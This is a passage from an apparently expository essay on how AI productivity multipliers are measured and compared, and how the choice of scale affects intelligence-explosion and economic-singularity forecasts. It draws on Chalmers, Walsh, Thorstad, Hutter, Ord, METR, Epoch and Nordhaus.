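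Her error rate halves, but she also produces 1.67 times as many results. In 100 hours she used to produce 100 results containing 10 errors, and she now produces 167 results containing about 8.3. The number of errors that other people have to find and correct therefore falls by only 17 per cent.

The figure for her field does not account for accuracy and is sensitive to λ. If λ were 0.8, progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The computation figure depends almost entirely on the hardware, and a more efficient program that gave her the same help would lower it.

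### Five ways comparisons fail

Comparisons between multipliers can mix different quantities, baselines or scales. They can also generalise from selected tasks, or treat an individual's gain as a group's.

Ratios of different quantities can look comparable because they have no units. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how much AI adds to people's ability to cause harm by dividing their performance with AI by their performance without it. They argue that this ratio is comparable across studies, whether they measure accuracy, items per minute or quality ratings. The researcher is a counterexample, because her ratio is 1.06 for accuracy and 1.67 for speed.

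They also suggest 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that should worry safety researchers. But if 30 per cent of people can already do a dangerous task unaided, the ratio of success rates cannot exceed 3.3, even if AI lets everyone succeed. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has created a new ability. A small trial could produce an infinite ratio by chance. If 20 unaided participants each have a 3 per cent chance of success, there is a 54 per cent chance that all of them fail.

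The same term often refers to different baselines. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for the gain of one AI model over another. "Baseline" can mean either the same people before they had AI or a separate group without it. When people are compared with their earlier selves, the measured gain also includes whatever they learned in the meantime.

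Unaided people are becoming harder to use as a baseline. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of people with AI. The experts said that baselines shifted as AI spread and that AI systems changed quickly. The online post *Cyborg evals* suggests comparing people who use the newest AI with people who use the current generation. Researchers could then multiply the results of successive trials together, provided the trials used similar people and tasks.

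Effect sizes convert gains on different scales into standard deviations, but the same gain can produce different effect sizes on different tests, because the spread of scores depends on the test as well as the people. The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis measured accuracy with as few as 15 images and as many as 500. Suppose people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and AI raises the average from 90 to 95 per cent. The effect size would be about 1 on a 500-image test and about 0.6 on a 15-image test, because luck adds more to the spread of scores on the shorter test.

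Measuring time saved on the tasks people choose to do with AI exaggerates the overall gain, because people use AI most where it helps most. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. He would appear to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but without ChatGPT he would not have spent the time to do most of these reviews.

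METR raises a similar objection to Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot increases overall productivity by about 17 per cent, and thinks the figure is probably too high. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that people regularly use Claude for 11 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by 80 per cent. The 80 per cent comes from requests people chose to give Claude. A translator might use it for a few suitable paragraphs and translate the rest unaided, so a fivefold speed-up on those paragraphs would not apply to all translation.

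Which results get published can also skew an average. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if people with AI beat people alone, so their average of 0.64 for that comparison may be too high. They found no such signs when the baseline was whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

An individual's gain may not raise the group's output. If ten researchers share a microscope that is already in use all day, each may prepare samples 1.67 times as fast while the laboratory produces no more images. The group's gain also depends on adoption. If only one researcher in ten becomes 1.67 times as productive, the field's total labour rises by about 7 per cent and, with λ at 0.5, its progress speeds up by about 3 per cent.

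### Conversions that work with extra data

Some conversions are sound once someone has measured the missing quantity.

| From | To | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on some tasks | Speed on the old job | Share of time those tasks took before AI |
| Speed on some tasks | Value produced | Shares of time before and after AI |
| Ratio of accuracies | Error rate or odds | Accuracy without AI |
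| Effect size | Ratio of average scores | Unaided average, spread of scores and a true zero |
| Gain over the person alone | Gain over the better partner | The AI's own score on the same tasks |
| Effect of offering AI | Effect of using it | Share of people who took up the offer |
| One person's output | A group's output | Adoption, and the capacity of shared stages such as review |
| Research labour | Rate of progress | λ, and how far equipment or computing power limits research |
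| IQ gain | Number of people above a given score | Spread of scores, and how many people gain |

These conversions still need assumptions. For example, dividing the average effect of offering AI by the share of people who used it gives the effect on users only if the offer had no effect on people who didn't use it.

The second row of the table can narrow the wide range for the value of the researcher's work. Cunningham gives a formula for people who divide their time as well as possible. If the affected tasks took a share *s* of the time before AI and became β times faster, then

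multiplier on value = (1 − *s* + *s*β^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

As before, σ describes how easily one kind of work replaces another. Researchers can work out σ from the ratio of hours people spend on affected tasks to hours they spend on other tasks, which changes by a factor of β^(σ − 1).

For the researcher, *s* is 0.6 and β is 3. The ratio of her hours on the affected tasks to her hours on the rest was 60 to 40, or 1.5. If she now spends 75 per cent of her time on the affected tasks, that ratio has doubled to 3, so 3^(σ − 1) is 2 and σ is about 1.63. Her multiplier on value is then 2.1. If she still spends 60 per cent, σ is 1 and the multiplier is 3^0.6, or 1.93. If she spends only a third, σ is 0 and the multiplier is 1.67, as in Amdahl's law.

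Cunningham warns that assuming a constant σ is risky when the time savings are large. Observing how the worker divides her time at several speed-ups would be safer. Both the formula and METR's ordering of old tasks, value and new tasks assume that she knows how much AI helps with each task.

Computation and IQ cannot yet be converted into research output in this way, because nobody has measured how discoveries depend on either of them.

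### What a published multiplier should state

Several groups have proposed standards that would make results easier to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues want shared benchmark tasks, quality thresholds and ways of paying participants. Paskov and colleagues collected solutions from experts, including agreed baselines, libraries of standard tasks and fixed versions of AI models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, does not yet cover everything studies of people using AI may need to report.

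*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the most detailed proposal for trials, with 33 guidelines. It recommends reporting effects in their original units as well as in standard deviations, with confidence intervals. It also includes a template for stating a result in one sentence, with blanks for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect, the comparison, the period and the limits of the claim. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

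The proposals differ on how many outcomes a study should emphasise. The guidelines call for researchers to choose one main outcome before they start. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for several well-defined measurements at key points in the work, because a single overall result hides how AI changes what people do. A team studying the invented researcher could otherwise choose from about ten multipliers after seeing the data, so it should name its main one in advance and publish the others too.

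The template is designed for trials, and forecasts such as Kurzweil's have no control group. A minimum that covers both would require anyone publishing a multiplier to state:

- the quantity and its unit, with the figures before and after as well as their ratio;
- the baseline, including which tools it allows and, where AI could do the task alone, the AI's own result;
- whether the gain belongs to a person, a team, a company or a whole field;
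- which tasks the figure covers, who chose them and what share of the work they make up;
- the period, and whether the gain happens once or repeats every year;
- whether the figure is a measurement, a self-report or the output of a model, with its range of uncertainty and main assumptions.

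## How the choice of scale changes a singularity forecast

Good's intelligence explosion can happen only if the gains stay large over many generations of machines. But equal gains on one scale can be shrinking gains on another, so two people can agree about everything the machines do and still disagree about whether intelligence is exploding. Other parts of the forecast, including most claims about infinite growth, are the same on a wide range of scales.

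### Machines that improve in proportion

Chalmers (2010) gave Good's argument a more careful form. He uses AI+ to mean a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ to mean one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. In his example of diminishing returns, the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, so intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

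Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose successive machines score 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, rising by 10 per cent each time. The logarithms of those scores (to base 10) are 1, 1.041 and 1.083. On this scale the first gain is 4.1 per cent, the second is 4.0 per cent and the 49th is only 1.4 per cent, although the machines are the same. Chalmers's answer is to allow only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive idea of intelligence, but intuition is a weak guide here because it ranks a person above a mouse without giving any ratio between them.

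Chalmers also tried to make the argument without a measure of intelligence. His second argument assumes a capacity *G*, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, in that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. It also assumes that some capacity *H* that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning, rises when *G* rises far enough. If *G* explodes, *H* explodes too. He thinks the ability to do science would more plausibly rise with *G* than the capacity to be happy would.

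This drops the word "intelligence" but still needs a ratio scale. In his formal version, if one system has 10 per cent more *G* than another, the best system it can create must have at least 10 per cent more *G* than the best the other can create. The logarithmic scores above violate this condition, because the first two machines differ by 4.1 per cent and the machines they build differ by only 4.0 per cent. The link between *G* and *H* requires only that a high enough *G* guarantees any given level of *H*, so a scale that ranks systems is enough.

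### Walsh and Thorstad on growth

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expects machines to surpass people within a few decades but doubts that runaway growth will follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* begins with his two quibbles about measurement, that exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date and that it becomes linear on a logarithmic scale.

The logarithm of a bank balance that earns compound interest also rises in a straight line, but the balance still grows exponentially in pounds, which is the unit people spend. Intelligence has no unit with a comparable practical use, so the best reply to Walsh is to forecast something whose amount does matter in practice, such as the number of discoveries in a year. Walsh doesn't pursue his objection, and assumes for the rest of his article that some reasonable scale exists.

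His objection about diminishing returns is more serious. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, a system can improve itself forever without ever exceeding double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … This is true, but the series grows very slowly. If the first generation added one unit of intelligence, the second half a unit and the third a third, it would take 12,367 generations to add ten units. At a generation a month, that is about a thousand years. So diminishing returns don't rule out unlimited growth, but an explosion would also require the generations to get much shorter.

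Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against a singularity is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He observed that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. Yampolskiy answers that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior at AI research, though he concedes that this is probably Walsh's best objection. Walsh's example is dated, since AI systems now write much of the code for their successors. His distinction still matters for measuring gains, because a higher score on speech recognition or any other task need not mean a proportionate rise in the ability to do AI research.

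In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute from relative growth in intelligence. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 accelerates in absolute terms, because it gains one unit and then two, but its relative growth is a steady 100 per cent. Most writers on the intelligence explosion claim that relative growth would accelerate too. Thorstad cites a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and the evidence for them thin.

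A defender of a singularity forecast can drop the claim that growth becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A curve that heads for infinity can still describe events best for a while, and if capability rises steeply in that time, the curve may cover a very large range of capability. A radical forecast doesn't need such a curve, since by Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years.

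Thorstad also argues that computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved at best linearly. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and challenges defenders of the singularity to supply measures that show exponential improvement. But his evidence for chess and Go consists of Elo ratings. As Ord points out, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with strength defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. The table leaves out draws and follows an imaginary program that gains 50 Elo points a year while its opponent never improves.

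| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress in computer chess is linear in Elo points, exponential in odds and slowing down in games won. The odds are the kind of measure Thorstad asked for, so linear Elo gains are poor evidence for or against his view. His second demand is harder to meet. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he asks in what sense computers could have become 33 million times more intelligent, and why such a gain should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI. The same question applies to odds in chess, since a program that wins a thousand games for every one it loses isn't a thousand times better at designing chess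 programs.

### Infinite intelligence at chess

Thorstad's opponents could go further and choose a scale on which intelligence becomes infinite. Hutter shows how easily this can happen by imagining a world that consists only of chess. A program there could in principle play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, although no practical computer can do this. Hutter gives the perfect program an intelligence of 1 and supposes that the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*. Programs then improve steadily until they become perfect at time 1.

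Rating the same programs by 1/(1 − *t*) gives a program with a skill of 0.9 a score of 10, one with 0.99 a score of 100, and one with 0.999 a score of 1,000. At time 1 the score is infinite. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but every program plays the same moves as before. Hutter thinks it probably wouldn't be a real intelligence explosion. The original scale seems more plausible to him, because a program with a skill of *t* + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one with a skill of *t*.

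The rescaling is less artificial than it looks, because it is nearly the same as reporting odds instead of percentages. If *t* is the share of games won, 1/(1 − *t*) is the odds of winning plus one. Hutter also sees a case for stretching the top of the scale, because among rivals who are all close to perfect, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives, as a split second can decide a race.

Hutter applies the same reasoning to a formal measure of universal intelligence that he helped develop. The measure averages how well an agent can be expected to achieve its goals across all the environments it might face, giving more weight to simpler ones, and produces a score between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. Taken at face value, a maximum score makes an intelligence explosion impossible. But Hutter argues that if people are near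 the bottom of the scale, machines could still improve so much that people would experience it as an explosion. He doubts that people are close to the top, though he can't rule it out.

A bounded scale can also hide a real obstacle. In Yudkowsky's example of AI systems that speed up their own hardware, computing speed follows 4/(4 − *t*) and becomes infinite after four years. The time per calculation is the reciprocal of speed, so it falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the same date. Nothing becomes infinite on this scale, but a calculation that takes no time is as impossible as infinite speed, unlike perfect chess, which is possible in principle.

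### Testing a growth rate for a singularity

Ord works out which kinds of growth reach infinity at a finite date. Let *A* be some measure of an AI's capability, and let *f*(*A*) be how fast *A* is rising when it has reached a given level. If *A* is rising by *f*(*A*) units a year, each small gain d*A* takes d*A*/*f*(*A*) years. Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ all the way to infinity gives

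time to reach infinity = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

As long as *f*(*A*) stays above zero, *A* has a singularity if and only if this integral is finite. The table applies the test to four growth rates, starting from *A* = 2 and using natural logarithms, and shows how many years each doubling takes.

| *f*(*A*) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
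| *A* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Never |
| *A* log *A* | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.10 | Never |
| *A*^1.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| *A*² | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The first row is ordinary exponential growth. In the other three rows the doubling time keeps shrinking, so growth is super-exponential and eventually overtakes every exponential. But under the *A* log *A* equation, *A* never reaches infinity, because the doubling times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. Yampolskiy's series of fractions has no limit for the same reason. *A* is squared every 0.69 years, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

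Many economic models, including the efficiency models built on Jones's equation, exclude this possibility because they assume that *f*(*A*) is a power of *A*, and every super-exponential power leads to a singularity. Ord thinks *A* log *A* could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they pick up ideas from one another. He later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same equation in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, partly because it avoids infinity. Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

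### What logarithms can remove

Walsh noted that taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth. It can also turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256 becomes 1, 2, 4, 8 in base-2 logarithms. Whether intelligence is growing super-exponentially therefore depends on the scale used to measure it.

A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, and taking logarithms is not enough. If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. When Yudkowsky's computing speed reaches 40, 400 and 4,000 times its starting value, the base-10 logarithms are about 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6. Each extra unit takes a tenth of the time the previous one took, so the logarithm, like the speed, passes every finite number before the fourth year ends.

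Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. Switching between similar measures never changes whether a forecast has a singularity or when it comes. Elo points and odds of winning are similar, but odds and the share of games won are not, because the share can never exceed 100 per cent. Hutter's chess example creates a singularity without changing the play by replacing a bounded measure with an unbounded one.

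An early mathematical description of black holes had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remained under any choice. Ord applies the same distinction to AI. A forecaster who finds a singularity in one measure should check whether another reasonable measure of the same progress reaches its maximum on that date.

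### The time each generation takes

An equation for *f*(*A*) treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in steps. They have to design, train and test one model before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and finds that it matters more for a singularity than the size of the gains.

Under the rule *f*(*A*) = *A*², starting from *A* = 1, continuous growth makes *A* infinite after one year. If an improved system appears only once a year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The doublings still keep getting shorter, but *A* is finite at every date, because only finitely many steps fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any rule, however steep, as long as the generation time has a lower limit above zero.

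A singularity in this setting needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described one way this could happen, in a model that Yudkowsky later condensed and in which each doubling of computing speed halves the wait for the next. According to Ord, Moravec later showed that the halving isn't essential. If the first generation takes two years, the second a quarter as long, the third a ninth as long, and so on, the total is about 3.3 years. But if the later generations take a half, a third, a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total grows without limit.

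Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Two of his examples show that easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other.

- In one process, generation *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Starting from 1, *A* reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after two years and a month it is a number with 620 digits. It never has a singularity.
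- In the other, generation *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n*. After ten years it has added about 10, after fifty years about 69 and after a century about 516. Seven months later it is infinite.

The first process is more explosive for any practical purpose, so whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how much will change within a person's lifetime.

Generation times also help settle Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find. He cites research showing that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. Like Elo ratings, this evidence depends on the unit. By 2014, each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the percentage growth rate, but because chips had about three million times as many transistors, each researcher added over 100,000 times as many transistors a year.

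The disagreement about units disappears if one asks how long the next doubling will take. The effort needed per doubling rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before. In Solomonoff's model, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the second doubling takes about 1.14 years instead of one, the third about 0.65 instead of 0.5, and the singularity comes after 4.7 years instead of four. On the model's assumptions, the diminishing returns that Thorstad cites would delay an explosion by only eight months.

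His argument about bottlenecks is a stronger objection, because Solomonoff's model leaves out mines, factories and power stations. If no generation can take less than a month, there is no singularity, and growth becomes exponential, though still very fast. Computing speed doubles five times in just under four years and once a month after that. It has risen 64-fold after four years, when it would be infinite in the original model, and about 260,000-fold after five.

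Ord thinks there is likely a minimum generation time. Redesigning the machines that print chips takes decades, designing a better way to train models takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The shortest improvement loops change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over research, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off at some limit.

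### Judging a curve from part of it

In the table of growth rates, the second, third and fourth doublings under *A* log *A* take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years, and the first three under *A*^1.5 take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.21 years. An observer who saw only those doublings could hardly tell the two curves apart, especially with today's rough measures of AI capability, even though the *A*^1.5 curve becomes infinite soon afterwards and the *A* log *A* curve always stays finite.

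Better data would not entirely solve the problem. The integral runs to infinity, so whether there is a singularity depends on how *f*(*A*) behaves at levels nobody has observed. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, growth over a finite period can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out. If *A* grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, many economic models would imply a singularity, but there would never be one if the growth rate just kept rising by 10 percentage points a month. He still counts it as some evidence for an explosion if doubling *A* more than doubles its rate of growth, but he would also want to know how that relationship is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

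Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model, fitted to population growth, that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad objects similarly to the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had suggested that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet unable to design a computer.

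Both criticisms are fair, though Chalmers's argument needs a weaker assumption than Thorstad suggests. The proportionality thesis has to hold only for some class of AI systems, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. The limits of local evidence also apply to the case against Chalmers, since slow progress in the past, on any scale, can't show that AI systems will hit diminishing returns before they reach superintelligence.

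### Two measures of recent AI progress

Two of the most widely used measures of AI progress seem to show different patterns of growth. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has been growing exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly linearly since 2024.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, one of 214 minutes. The horizon rose 61-fold, or about six doublings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the same two models 125.8 and 150 points on its index, a rise of 24, so one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about four points. METR later cut its recent values by up to 20 per cent, which would remove at most a third of a doubling.

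If Epoch published 2^(index/4) instead of its index, the result would double about as often as METR's measure. If METR published the number of doublings since GPT-4, its exponential trend would become a straight line. The same models can therefore be described as improving exponentially or steadily, and neither description is evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

A change of pace is more informative because it should appear on both scales. When progress suddenly speeds up, the ratio of the new speed to the old at that moment is the same on every smooth scale, since stretching the scale there stretches both speeds equally. Epoch finds that its best score has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. METR's doubling time was 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, so recent growth was about 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic's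 later estimate of a roughly four-month doubling time would make recent growth about 1.6 times as fast. The measures agree fairly well that progress sped up, but neither shows what caused it.

Extrapolating the time horizon to infinity would be the kind of mistake that Hutter's example illustrates. Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it fails. Suppose an AI is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task. With a horizon of one hour, it completes half of all one-hour tasks. With a horizon of 4 hours it completes 84 per cent of them, with 16 hours 96 per cent, and with 64 hours 99 per cent. With an infinite horizon it completes all of them, and all longer tasks of the same kind.

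Perfect reliability would cover only the kinds of task in METR's tests, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. An AI that achieved it might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or thinking creatively, and another AI might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. The time horizon is therefore not "similar", in Ord's sense, to a broader measure of intelligence, because it could become infinite while the broader measure stayed finite. He also thinks longer horizons alone are unlikely to shorten the generation time towards zero, since the horizon measures how long an AI can keep going, not how fast it works. In practice, METR's tasks go up to only about 16 hours, and METR considers measurements beyond that unreliable.

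Efficiency has a similar weakness. Even unlimited computing power might not let today's kinds of AI succeed in fields without a clear way to grade results, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

The table shows whether typical claims from singularity forecasts would still be true under any other measure of intelligence that ranks all systems in the same order.

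| Claim | Still true on the new scale? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI will overtake the best human researcher by 2035 | Yes | Only the order matters |
| With AI, a company gets as far in one week as it would in five weeks without it | Yes | It compares the times taken to reach the same level |
| Each generation of AI takes half as long as the last | Yes | It concerns time alone |
| AI will be 100 times as intelligent as a person | Not necessarily | The ratio depends on the scale |
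| AI is improving exponentially | Not necessarily | Its logarithm improves linearly |
| Returns to AI research are diminishing | Not necessarily | Stretching the top of the scale can make the gains grow |
| AI will become infinitely capable by 2045 | Only if the two measures are similar | A bounded measure reaches a maximum instead |

The second row is the research progress multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland use. This definition only requires us to recognise when two AIs have reached the same level, not to say how much more intelligent one is than the other. That makes the multiplier more robust than most multipliers in forecasts of AI progress, although estimating it still means guessing how long the work would have taken without AI.

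Such a multiplier can matter a great deal without any explosion. Ord considers the case where AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. Each year then brings what used to be a decade of progress, and society has a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond. Progress that was linear or exponential stays so, and a forecaster looking only for super-exponential growth would miss the danger. Ord suggests requiring leading AI laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training of new models and the later training on problems with checkable answers.

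## Forecasts based on economic growth or defined events

Forecasters can avoid choosing a scale for intelligence by predicting something else. Economists predict how fast output will grow, and output has a true zero. Other forecasters predict when a defined event will happen, such as an AI passing a set of tests, so someone only has to judge whether it has happened.

### How information could take over the economy

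In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, enough to double output in less than four years. He accepts that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, and cheaper computing can keep raising growth only if information can replace those inputs.

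Consumers could contribute to this substitution by spending more of their income on whatever computing makes cheap. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that consumers had instead shifted slightly away from what became cheaper, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if consumers switched completely, growth would rise only to the rate at which the information sector improves.

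Producers could have a much larger effect. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", and the elasticity of substitution, σ, again describes how easily one replaces the other. The table shows the share of income that would go to the owners of capital as capital grows and improves while labour stays fixed. The share is assumed to start at a third.

| Increase in capital, adjusted for quality | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 1.25 |
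|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5% | 33% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 0.05% | 33% | 67% |
| 33,000 times | Under 0.01% | 33% | 80% |

When σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and more computers add almost nothing. When σ is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. When σ is above 1, capital's share heads for 100 per cent, and the economy increasingly consists of information capital producing more information capital. Leaving out wear and tear, growth then follows

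growth rate of output = *h* + *s* × (output / capital)

where *h* is how fast capital improves and *s* is the share of output that people invest. As capital improves, each unit produces more, so the second term keeps rising. Suppose *h* is 10 per cent and the second term is also 10 per cent, which makes growth 20 per cent. The second term doubles about every seven years, so growth reaches 30 per cent after seven years, 50 per cent after fourteen and 90 per cent after twenty-one.

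Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages are rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80.

The growth rate in this model rises without limit, but output is finite at every date, as it is under the *A* log *A* equation. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus does not distinguish this from growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. No machine in the model has to design a better one, so an economic singularity could happen without an intelligence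 explosion. An intelligence explosion could also happen without an economic singularity if σ is below 1.

### Nordhaus's six tests, rerun in 2026

Nordhaus derived six tests of whether the United States was approaching such a singularity and applied them to data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six and adds other indicators. The last column of the table gives its ratings from 1 July 2026.

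| Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | σ was close to 1 | Ambiguous | Test dropped |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | It had gained almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | Strong |
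| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | Test dropped |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It was rising overall, though computer equipment's share had fallen | Positive | One strong and two mild indicators |
| Unmeasured gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative | Test dropped |

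Even the two tests with positive results put the singularity far away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The choice of scale changes the date little. A share that starts at 40 per cent and gains 0.47 percentage points a year takes 85 years to reach 80 per cent. If the ratio of capital's share to labour's grew by a constant percentage instead, starting at the same pace, it would take about 92 years.

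The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence" overall. The lab simulates what each indicator would probably have looked like if its trend had gone flat in 2010, and calls the evidence strong if the actual figure matches or exceeds 95 per cent of the simulations. An old trend can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing, and the lab says both of its strong indicators are continuing old trends. These two indicators correspond to the two tests that Nordhaus scored as positive.

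If all twelve trends had been flat, chance alone would put about two or three indicators at mild or above. Six reached that level, and none is low enough for the lab to count as contradictory evidence. Because several indicators overlap, this modestly supports a slow shift towards capital, and it does not suggest sudden acceleration.

The lab dropped the test based on the capital-output ratio partly because it thinks the ratio could rise or fall in an explosion. Each unit of capital might produce ever more output, which would lower the ratio. If so, the slow fall that Nordhaus counted against a singularity is not evidence against one.

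Recent productivity figures are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the past decade. He thinks investment in AI is starting to raise productivity, but wants to see several more periods of growth to confirm it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* describes one possible cause, which is that firms can cut surplus staff hours that they kept through a downturn, raising output per hour without any new technology. Even if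 AI caused the whole rise, productivity growing at 2.7 per cent a year would take 26 years to double.

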